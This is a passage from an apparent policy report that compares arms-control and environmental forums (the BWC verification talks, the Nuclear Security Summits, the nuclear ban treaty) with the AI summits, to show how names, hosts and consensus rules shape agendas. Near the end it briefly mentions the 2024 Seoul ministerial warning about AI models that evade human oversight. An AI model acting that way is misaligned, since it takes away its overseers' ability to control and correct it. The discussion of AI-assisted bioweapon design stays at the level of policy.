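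The deadlock ended when interests shifted. The United States and China agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, chemical companies had alternatives to sell, and the protocol already had a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The protocol's members can also adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. They did not need to vote in Kigali, but an objector there, unlike one at a COP, knew it might be outvoted.

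A narrow title therefore delayed the supporters of HFC controls by about seven years and drew them into a long legal argument, but it did not stop them. Their case was unusually strong because the new danger was a direct by-product of the treaty's success. A risk less closely connected to a treaty's title would be much easier to exclude.

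## The Biological Weapons Convention and the risks outside its title

For about twenty years, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not negotiate on how to verify compliance, although the convention's title covers that subject much more clearly than the Montreal Protocol's title covered HFCs. The title and the host city stayed the same throughout, so something else must explain why the subject disappeared and why part of it came back in 2022.

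### A ban that depends on purpose

Governments agreed the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its 189 member states may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). (Article I does not list use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but the members have since agreed that the convention rules it out too.)

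Article I bans biological agents and toxins of any type or quantity that has no protective, medical or other peaceful justification, along with equipment for delivering them as weapons. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. A state may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but may not produce tonnes of it to use against an enemy. Because Article I lists no specific agents or techniques, it already covers a weapon designed with an AI model, the danger ministers had in mind when they cited the convention at Seoul.

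This breadth makes compliance with the convention hard to verify. Verification means checking whether states keep their promises, through declarations, inspections or other evidence. Inspectors at a nuclear or chemical plant can compare the material that goes in with the material that comes out. CBW Events' *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (2025) explains that this works badly in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. The members also have no common list of what inspectors would look at, whether laboratories, other facilities or stocks of pathogens. Inspectors who find a tank of bacteria still have to work out what its owner intends to use it for.

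The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

### One city and a changing chair

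The members meet in Geneva, and the chair rotates among three regional groups: the Western states, the Eastern European states and the Non-Aligned Movement (mostly developing countries). The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the Non-Aligned group supplied the chair of the annual meeting in 2023 and that Clare Walsh of Australia chaired it in 2025. The AI summits change host and chair together, so the BWC can help show what happens when only the chair changes.

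The members set the programme at a review conference, which they normally hold every five years. A new chair inherits that programme and cannot rename the meeting or choose its themes. Unfinished business drops out unless the members agree to keep it in the next programme, whereas at the climate conferences it returns automatically.

The permanent staff are too few to make up for this. Five officials and an intern served as the secretariat of the 2025 meeting, and the members decide what the staff may do.

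### How verification left the agenda

The convention's members once worked mainly on verification. In September 1993 a group of government experts reported that it had identified 21 possible measures, some on site and some remote, and that some of them would strengthen the convention. In 1994 a special conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol, and negotiations began the next year. By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had proposed a compromise text under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

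In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further drafting could not fix it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets. The first claim was reasonable, because a laboratory can easily destroy and regrow its stocks. Supporters of the protocol thought that inspections could still deter cheats by making a secret programme riskier and more expensive.

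The review conference that autumn went worse. On its last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate altogether. Other members refused, and the conference suspended itself for a year because it could not agree on a final text. When it resumed in November 2002, the members settled for annual meetings on five topics:

- national laws to carry out the convention
- the security of dangerous pathogens
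- responses to suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks
- the surveillance of infectious disease
- codes of conduct for scientists

The meetings were to "discuss, and promote common understanding" on these topics, and had no power to negotiate. The topics did not include verification, although it is much closer to the purpose of a weapons treaty than disease surveillance is. Later review conferences kept the same model with different topics.

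The members never cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. When they created another working group in 2022, they noted that the new group did not "supersede, supplant or change" the 1994 mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The mandate to negotiate verification has therefore existed for more than thirty years, but for most of that time no meeting has acted on it.

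### The partial return since 2022

At the Ninth Review Conference, in December 2022, the members put verification back on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said in a United Nations transcript that the main achievement had been to "break a 21-year-old deadlock". The members set up a working group on strengthening the convention and gave it seven subjects, including "compliance and verification", science and technology, transparency, and help for poorer members with the peaceful uses of biology. The group had 15 days of meetings a year until 2026. The members urged it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and required it to work by consensus.

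The working group missed that date. During 2024, many members wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to adopt the parts that were ready, but Russia blocked the plan in December 2024 by interpreting the group's mandate differently, CBW Events reports. The seventh session ended a year later with delegates on page 21 of a 29-page draft and about half the text agreed. They adopted only a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

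The annual meeting of all the members opened three days later and lasted one day instead of three. Russia objected to observers' right to take part, as it had in the previous two years, so the members could not adopt their rules of procedure or discuss anything of substance. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported the Russian position, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The 2023 and 2025 chairs came from different regional groups, and neither could overcome the objection.

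The talks went faster in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft. That figure makes a deal look closer than it was, because the agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had also warned in February that the remaining parts might be the hardest.

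The most difficult disagreement was about trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The members also disagreed about whether the bodies they were creating should work by consensus. All seven subjects are in one report, so a dispute over export licences can block an otherwise acceptable text on verification.

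The working group's final five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they do, the group's report goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Bencini warned in August that failure could send them "back to square one", meaning 2021, before the group existed.

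Even if members agreed on the draft, it would only create another group, open to all of them, to examine "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and would not introduce inspections. Some members wanted the group to meet for 20 days a year. After four years of talks, members would still be discussing verification, but in a dedicated group rather than in 15 days shared with six other subjects. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that members still disagree about the group's aim, with some insisting that every verification measure be legally binding and others willing to accept a mixture.

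### AI within the convention

The United States, which had ended the earlier negotiations, made the most prominent proposal on AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov quickly endorsed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other members to worry less about the details and use the political opening.

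The idea came with few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer who has followed the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the United States submitted no working paper on it to the working group. Instead, the United States held a lunchtime event during the one-day annual meeting in December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, without connecting it to AI.

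These uses could be valuable, especially for small countries that struggle with the paperwork. But software can only compare the information that states provide, and the members have not agreed what they must provide. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, though it could improve trust by helping them collect and interpret information. The American delegation did little to help the members reach agreement. In August 2026 it was among those questioning the words "legally-binding" in the verification text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

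The members might also need to assess the danger from AI. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment.

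The draft report proposes a science and technology mechanism. A review group would report to the members every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation every five years. The October 2025 draft also encourages states to monitor, voluntarily, technologies that others could misuse, but its section on science refers to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. The yearly report would probably do more to keep AI on the agenda than the American proposal, because it would not depend on one president's interest.

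### What the word "weapons" leaves to others

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The leak was an accident, but the convention applied because the laboratory was making a weapon. It would barely have applied if the same spores had escaped from a vaccine factory. The convention's prohibitions depend on a hostile purpose, which natural outbreaks, accidents in civilian laboratories and risky experiments with peaceful aims all lack.

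Most of this work falls to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under its International Health Regulations, countries must report dangerous outbreaks whatever their origin. WHO also publishes voluntary guidance on laboratory safety and on research that others could misuse. Alleged attacks come under the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons, which the General Assembly authorised in 1987, outside the convention. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states asked for a review of the mechanism's guidelines, which governments have barely changed since 1990 (闫, 2026, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*). They cited scientific progress and new threats such as biological terrorism. Other governments may fear that a review would weaken the mechanism. In the BWC talks of August 2025, some delegations said they did not want anything to affect the mechanism until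 a verification system was working.

The newest instrument is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries cannot join it until they finish an annex. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

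Governments missed their May 2026 target for finishing the annex, and a seventh round of talks in July also ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the agreement itself, joined the leadership of the annex negotiations (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The new target is the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

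The negotiators have struggled even to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The version under discussion in September 2026 covered any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. This is nearly the reverse of Article I, because it depends on what a pathogen can do rather than its intended use. That wording would cover engineered viruses as well as natural ones.

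But the annex is about sharing pathogens, so it would not help a government decide whether a laboratory should create one. The agreement also gives WHO no power to direct national laws. Suppose a laboratory uses an AI model to make a virus more transmissible because it wants to design a better vaccine. The BWC permits the work if its purpose is peaceful. WHO can offer advice, and national authorities may or may not have rules. No international body has the power to inspect the laboratory or stop the experiment. The gap in international rules is larger for this risk than for any other biological risk, and better AI tools are likely to widen it by making such experiments easier.

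Trump's 2025 speech came close to making this gap an issue for the convention. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a theory that remains disputed, and presented enforcing the BWC as the remedy. If the United States followed up, it would be asking members to discuss risky research in a forum whose title is about weapons. States with large civilian laboratories could answer, with some justification, that the discussion belongs at the WHO.

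### The title, the consensus rule and the American refusal

The five places used for the AI summits also help to trace verification through the convention's history.

| Place | 1995–2001 | 2002–2022 | Since the 2022 conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Present: a ban on weapons covers checking it | Present: no change | Present: no change |
| Mandate | Present: the Ad Hoc Group | Present, but no meeting used it | Present: one of seven subjects |
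| Agenda | Present | Absent | Present in the working group |
| Agreed text | Absent: members never adopted the protocol | Absent | Undecided: a draft plan for further talks |
| Follow-up task | Present: draft a protocol | Absent | Present: report to the next review conference |

The title stayed the same in all three periods, so it cannot explain the loss of verification or its return. The host and the chair cannot explain the loss either, because the members met in Geneva throughout and Tóth presided over both the Ad Hoc Group and the review conference that broke down.

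The Clinton administration had taken part in the negotiations, but the Bush administration rejected their result in its first year. The explanation based on interests predicts this change in position. The American refusal may also have spared other governments from having to state their own objections. Meyer, who served in Brazil's delegation in Geneva at the time, recalled that the members were still far apart on many fundamental issues in the protocol.

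But one state's refusal could stop the talks only because of the consensus rule. Richard Guthrie argues in CBW Events that without this rule the Ad Hoc Group could have continued, as several delegates wanted. He is probably right, but it is less clear that the talks would have led to a treaty. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, and other countries might not have accepted inspections of their own companies while American competitors were exempt.

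WHO's members can vote, and in May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and took no part. The other members adopted the agreement without it, but they still have to agree on its annex before the treaty can take effect.

The consensus rule also lets any state block a decision, so the objector can change from one occasion to the next and need not be the strongest state. The United States stopped the protocol, Russia stripped the annual meetings of substance, and Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that objected in the working group's recent sessions. In 2022, verification returned to the agenda because no state objected. The wording probably helped, since "possible legally-binding measures" commits a sceptical government to very little.

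The title matters more for risks outside the convention, though it does not always keep them off the agenda. Members discussed disease surveillance and pathogen security for years under a title about weapons, because nobody had a strong reason to stop them. The consensus rule already lets any member block a subject, and a narrow title gives a reluctant state a respectable reason to do so.

Some delegates have begun privately discussing using a different forum if the working group fails. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice. It has no article on peaceful cooperation, so a dispute over trade could not hold up talks on investigating attacks. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a forum based on it would have a weaker claim to discuss the laboratories where states might develop them.

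## The Nuclear Security Summits and the humanitarian conferences on nuclear weapons

Governments that find existing forums deadlocked can also start a new one and choose whom to invite. In April 2009, US President Barack Obama promised in Prague to host a summit on nuclear security the following year. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The summits were not based on a treaty and their joint texts were not legally binding, which makes them the closest precedent for the AI summits. Unlike the AI summits, they kept the same title and main subject under three different hosts.

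### What "nuclear security" covered

Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, explains the reasoning behind them in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018). A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Designs for a crude bomb are publicly available, but terrorists do not have the large industrial plant needed to make these materials. The best way to prevent nuclear terrorism is therefore to guard the materials or get rid of them. At the summits, "nuclear security" meant keeping them away from thieves, smugglers and terrorists.

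The term "nuclear security" did not cover what governments might do with their own weapons. In the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), the leaders called nuclear security a goal they shared "in addition to" disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers those three subjects. Under it, five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Holgate writes that the summits "focused narrowly" on the security of material and left the NPT's "increasingly bitter debates" to the forums designed for them.

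The summits also covered only civilian material. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, they did not address the security of military stocks, which by most estimates make up more than 80% of the world's weapons-usable material. The civilian material was probably the easiest to steal, since some of it fuelled research reactors on university campuses.

Some governments tried to widen the summits' agenda. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that several states pushed for stronger language on disarmament and held up agreement on the 2012 communiqué until the last days before the summit. Because the leaders adopted these texts by consensus, the nuclear powers could block stronger language. The consensus rule kept the agenda narrow, just as it kept verification off the agenda in the biological weapons talks.

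The guest list suited the subject. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, written ten years after the last summit, Holgate says her team picked about 50 countries that together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states came, and the organisers did not invite the ninth, North Korea. CSIS reports that American officials had first wanted about 20 countries. The number grew to 47 for the first summit and 53 for the second, nearly twice as many as at Bletchley Park. CSIS thought the result satisfied few people, because the group was too large for an intimate discussion but small enough to offend the countries left out.

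### One title under three hosts

The Arms Control Association's account shows how the summits developed.

| Summit | Countries | Joint pledges | What the host added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | 47 | none | a detailed work plan and the first national pledges |
| Seoul, 2012 | 53 | 13 | radioactive sources, and the link between security and safety after the Fukushima accident |
| The Hague, 2014 | 53 | 14 | an exercise in which leaders responded to an imaginary radioactive device, and closer work with industry |
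| Washington, 2016 | 52 | 21 | plans for five international bodies to continue the work |

Each host changed something, but the main aim stayed the same. Leaders in Washington committed to "strengthen nuclear security and reduce the threat of nuclear terrorism", and *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) uses nearly the same words to describe how the summits in Seoul and The Hague continued that effort.

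South Korea widened the agenda of the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012 and of the AI summit in 2024. In 2012 it mainly added radioactive sources, which hospitals and factories use and which a terrorist could put in a "dirty bomb". Holgate writes that such a bomb would probably not kill people, but would spread panic and cost billions to clean up. A dirty bomb is therefore far less dangerous than a nuclear explosion, but preventing one requires similar guards and border checks. In 2024 South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, which take time away from catastrophic risk and do not help to reduce it.

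The most obvious reason for the continuity is that the summits had one sponsor. Obama was president throughout, and his government stayed closely involved when other countries hosted. CSIS suggests that the organisers should have given the Korean and Dutch leaders more autonomy, but the lack of it helped keep the subject on the agenda. The AI summits had no such sponsor after Sunak lost power in July 2024.

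The same kind of preparatory group also worked on every summit. Each leader appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who could speak for them, and the sherpas had deputies called sous-sherpas. BASIC (2016), a think tank that works on nuclear weapons, adds a third rank, the "yaks", and says these officials did most of the hard bargaining in private well before the leaders met. Holgate recalls that many of the sherpas' meetings were taken up with seating, speaking order and delegation size. She led the sous-sherpas, who worked on the communiqué, the pledges and briefings about the threat. A new host therefore took over a network of officials who knew the subject and had unfinished work.

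Countries' pledges gave the later Nuclear Security Summits work to do. At the first summit, 30 countries announced 67 specific measures, known as "house gifts", such as converting a research reactor to safer fuel. About 80% were complete before the Seoul summit, according to the Arms Control Association, and in Seoul every participating state submitted a voluntary progress report. A host that wanted to change the subject would have had to set aside the progress that some 50 governments had come to report.

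From 2012, groups of states also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". These could go further than the communiqué because states that disliked a pledge could stay out of it. In 2014 the first three summit hosts, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, led a group of 35 states that promised to meet the intent of security recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. China and India joined two years later. Many participants told CSIS's researcher that these voluntary pledges were the most substantive part of the summits.

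The safety promises that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 resemble the "house gifts" of the Nuclear Security Summits, which were voluntary pledges by individual countries. Countries normally reported on their pledges at the next nuclear summit, but reporting on the Seoul promises was not a normal part of the Paris AI summit.

It is hard to say which of these arrangements mattered most, because they were all in place at the same time and all the summits took place under one American president.

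### What the summits achieved

Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 commitments over the four summits, between 8 and 30 for each state. The White House (2016) counted just over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 at the last. The larger figure probably includes every promise in the leaders' statements and progress reports. The White House also said that states had carried out more than three-quarters of the first 260, but as the summits' sponsor it had an interest in reporting a high figure.

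The removal of material is better evidence of the summits' effect than the number of promises. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that at least eight participating states gave up all their weapons-usable material during the summits. By 2018, South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe had no highly enriched uranium left. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also report that only 22 countries still had weapons-usable material, down from more than 50, but that peak came long before 2010, so the summits can account for only part of the fall.

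Ukraine is probably the clearest case. It promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and had removed all of it by the Seoul summit, two years before Russia annexed Crimea.

The summits also helped bring an amendment to an existing treaty into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material covered civilian material in international transport. In 2005 governments agreed to extend it to material stored and used inside each country, but few had ratified the amendment by 2009. Ratifications then rose fourfold according to Holgate's later account, or fivefold according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, and the amendment took effect in May 2016.

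Some of this would have happened anyway, because the United States had been paying to remove and protect material abroad since the Soviet Union collapsed. Holgate argues that experts already knew what to do, but leaders lacked the political will to take expensive decisions until a popular president invited them and gave them a date by which to announce something. She ran the project, so she is not a neutral source, but the timing of the Ukrainian removal and of the ratifications fits her explanation.

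The summits achieved less in other areas. There are still no binding international rules or inspections to check how well a country guards its material. Attempts in 2016 to recognise whole regions as free of highly enriched uranium failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of using it, for example in naval reactors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) found "troubling gaps" in the global system when the series ended.

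### Russia leaves and the series ends

Russia attended the summit in The Hague in March 2014, days after annexing Crimea, but later withdrew from preparations for the last summit, held in Washington in 2016. Its officials said the summits had achieved their purpose. BASIC attributes the decision to worsening relations with the West, which is more convincing because Russia also cut off its cooperation on nuclear security with the United States. Russia, which had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material, was the only earlier participant that did not attend the Washington summit.

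The narrow subject had limited disputes about disarmament, but the summits were still vulnerable to a quarrel about something else. CSIS thinks their close identification with the United States made this worse. American officials had offered Russia the chance to host the second summit, but it did not do so. CSIS contrasts the summits with the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership that the two countries co-chaired and that Russia did not leave in 2014. Shared leadership may have helped for a while, though the partnership suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

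In the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016), the leaders ended the summit series in its existing format and adopted action plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative and a group of donor countries. Forty states also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials would meet at least once a year, according to the White House's *Gift Basket on Sustaining Action to Strengthen the Global Nuclear Security Architecture*. The group could recommend further summits, according to World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*, but none has been held since.

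This handover was much more careful than any AI summit's, but it only partly worked. The IAEA's ministerial meetings on nuclear security were the main hope for continuing the summits' work. In 2018 Holgate wrote that the December 2016 meeting had been less ambitious than the one in 2013, and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. In 2024 the delegations could not agree on a final statement. In her later article, Holgate says that global attention to nuclear terrorism has "undeniably waned".

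CSIS and Holgate disagree about the reason. CSIS says that states left out of the summits refused to build on conclusions they had not helped to write. Holgate says the countries arguing in 2016 were essentially the same ones that had been most active at the summits, and that they argued about money, military material and disarmament. Both may be partly right, since she also mentions lingering resentment about exclusivity. If she is right about the main cause, inviting everyone from the start would not have solved the problem. The leaders had set the old disputes aside for six years, and their diplomats resumed them once the leaders stopped paying attention.

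The summits' lasting results came mostly from work that governments had finished. Uranium removed from a country stays out, and a treaty amendment stays in force, even if officials lose interest. Fewer AI tasks can be finished in this way because companies keep releasing new models. Safety tests have to be repeated, and a threshold that made sense in 2024 may need changing two years later. An AI forum therefore depends more on continued attention from officials, which the nuclear summits did not secure for the work that followed them.

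### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

While these summits were going on, another group of governments held conferences on a danger the summits left out, the nuclear powers' own weapons. Diplomats had usually discussed these weapons in terms of deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects a nuclear response. At the conferences, governments asked what would happen to people if a weapon exploded, by design or by accident, and who could help them.

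Supporters of the humanitarian framing chose it deliberately. In 2010 the members of the NPT, including the five recognised nuclear powers, expressed deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then framed three conferences around that phrase.

| Conference | Governments attending | Nuclear-armed states present |
|---|---|---|
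| Oslo, Norway, March 2013 | 127 | India, Pakistan |
| Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014 | 146 | India, Pakistan |
| Vienna, Austria, December 2014 | 158 | India, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States |

This framing changed who could speak with authority. Military planners and countries with arsenals know most about deterrence, but the experts on burns, radiation and failed harvests are doctors, relief workers, climate scientists and survivors. Countries without nuclear weapons also have as much reason to speak as any other, because fallout crosses borders. The chair in Oslo concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion. In Nayarit, the Mexican chair went further and called for a legally binding instrument. In Vienna, the Austrian government pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states eventually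 supported its pledge.

The five recognised nuclear powers jointly stayed away from the Oslo conference, arguing that it would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. Britain and the United States attended the Vienna conference but opposed a ban.

The Obama administration stayed away from the humanitarian conference in Nayarit in February 2014 but joined the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague the following month. Its arsenal and its view of deterrence had not changed, so the framing of the meetings must have mattered, but it mattered because of American interests. A meeting about nuclear terrorism required no change to the US arsenal, while a meeting about the effects of nuclear weapons was likely to end in a demand to abolish them. Framing can therefore influence whether a state attends by changing which of its interests a meeting affects.

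The conferences also continued after losing their first host, Norway. Its government changed in October 2013, and in 2016 it voted against starting negotiations on a ban and later took no part in them. Mexico and Austria had taken over as hosts before that vote. The conferences had no single sponsor comparable to the United States, but several governments and a large campaign network wanted the same result.

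### A ban without the nuclear powers

Supporters of a ban then needed a forum in which to negotiate it. The permanent forum for such treaties, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, and BASIC noted in 2016 that it had achieved nothing concrete for 20 years. Supporters went instead to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Despite objections from American allies, an Assembly working group recommended negotiations in 2016. That December the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to begin them.

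None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the 2017 talks, and almost all the countries under American nuclear protection stayed away too. On 7 July governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, which had hosted the third Nuclear Security Summit, cast the vote against. It was the only NATO member taking part and said the treaty was incompatible with its obligations to the alliance.

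The treaty took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Unlike a summit declaration, the treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so.

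Under the treaty's text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a member that has to eliminate nuclear weapons must report on its progress at every meeting until it has finished, and the members must choose an authority to verify the elimination. This reporting duty is stronger than any at the security summits, but no state with a nuclear arsenal has joined the treaty, so these provisions are unused. According to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), the members were still discussing which institutions and technologies could verify disarmament if a nuclear-armed state joined.

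### The first review conference, 2026

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president was Ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. By the time of the conference, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together just over half the world's countries. Growth has slowed, with only two parties added since the United Nations counted 73 in March 2025.

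The treaty's members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed on a mechanism to help the victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it over the longer term. Perera (2026) adds in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that they made their 15-member scientific advisory group permanent, that 46 states attended as observers, and that Indonesia will chair the next meeting in late 2028. The treaty therefore has a next meeting with a fixed subject, which the security summits lacked after 2016.

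The framing has also stayed the same. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, quotes the members calling nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urging all other states to join the treaty. IPPNW (2026), an international movement of doctors, chose a Finnish neurologist to address the conference, and a Hiroshima survivor, Setsuko Thurlow, described her sister's death. These speakers can explain the weapons' effects better than strategists can, but they are less likely to persuade a government that believes its weapons prevent a war.

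Austria and Mexico, two of the three countries that had hosted the humanitarian conferences, also held a side event with the campaign group ICAN on AI in nuclear command and control. The treaty's members can discuss this subject, which is outside the scope of the UN's AI dialogue, but none of them has a nuclear command system.

### What each framing cost

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the security summits until 2014, and seven attended in 2016. To keep them attending, the summits left out the largest danger, a nuclear war between states. The humanitarian conferences and the ban treaty focused on that danger, but nearly every government that could cause such a war stayed out.

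The summits produced more measurable results than the humanitarian conferences. They led states to remove nuclear material that could have been stolen, while no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the ban treaty. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the total is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026.

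Supporters of the ban reasonably answer that the nuclear powers achieve little when they do attend. All of them belong to the NPT except India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Yet allAfrica reports that the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome in 2026, for the third time in a row. If the nuclear powers would block any text on disarmament in a forum they attended, their absence matters less than it seems. Supporters also hope that a ban will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as they believe the landmine treaty did with landmines, even among countries that never joined it. That could take decades, and the nuclear powers' behaviour so far shows little sign of it.

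The comparison with AI is imperfect, because governments own nuclear weapons and companies own most frontier models. But frontier models also have few owners, most of them in the United States and China. Unlike either nuclear forum, the AI summits had tripled their signatories by New Delhi, where both countries signed a text that described no catastrophic danger.

The Seoul ministers' 2024 warning about non-state actors and chemical or biological weapons was closer to the approach of the nuclear security summits, because it let governments discuss a severe danger without discussing their own weapons programmes. Their warning about models that evade human oversight lacked this advantage, because that danger does not depend on terrorists and could begin inside a participating country's own leading company. The hosts of the nuclear summits never had to ask governments to accept comparable scrutiny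 of their own companies.

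## Whether names and hosts changed the AI agenda or only reflected politics

The AI summits have changed title and host three times since Bletchley, and the texts that governments agree at them no longer mention catastrophic risk. The reason cannot be determined from the summits alone, because titles, hosts and governments all changed within 27 months. But each possible explanation can also be checked against other forums and other dates.

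### Three explanations

The argument that names and hosts changed the AI agenda assumes that most governments care only a little about catastrophic risk, so a host can drop it without opposition. The 26 countries that endorsed both the Bletchley and the New Delhi declarations behaved as if this were true. If names and hosts caused the change, the same governments should have kept writing about severe risks in other forums, and the summits' agenda should have changed when a new host picked the themes.

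Some people think money and power set the agenda. After 2023, governments increasingly saw AI as a source of growth and military strength, companies lobbied against new rules, and American voters elected an administration that disliked talk of AI safety. On this view, hosts choose titles that the important guests they want to attract will accept. If this is right, language about risk should have faded wherever these governments meet, including in forums that kept their names, and it should return when their interests change again, whoever is hosting.

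A third view is that the early agenda was the mistake. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses extreme risks. Britain had invited a small group to spend two days on dangers that most of the world did not rank first. France and India then invited more countries and took up jobs, energy and access, which those countries had asked for. If the later summits corrected a narrow agenda, present harms should have gained the space that catastrophic risk lost, and catastrophic risk should have remained one subject among several.

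### France turned before the United States did

France had chosen the title and themes of its AI summit before Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) lists a commitment G7 leaders made in June 2024 to build on "the AI Action Summit in 2025".

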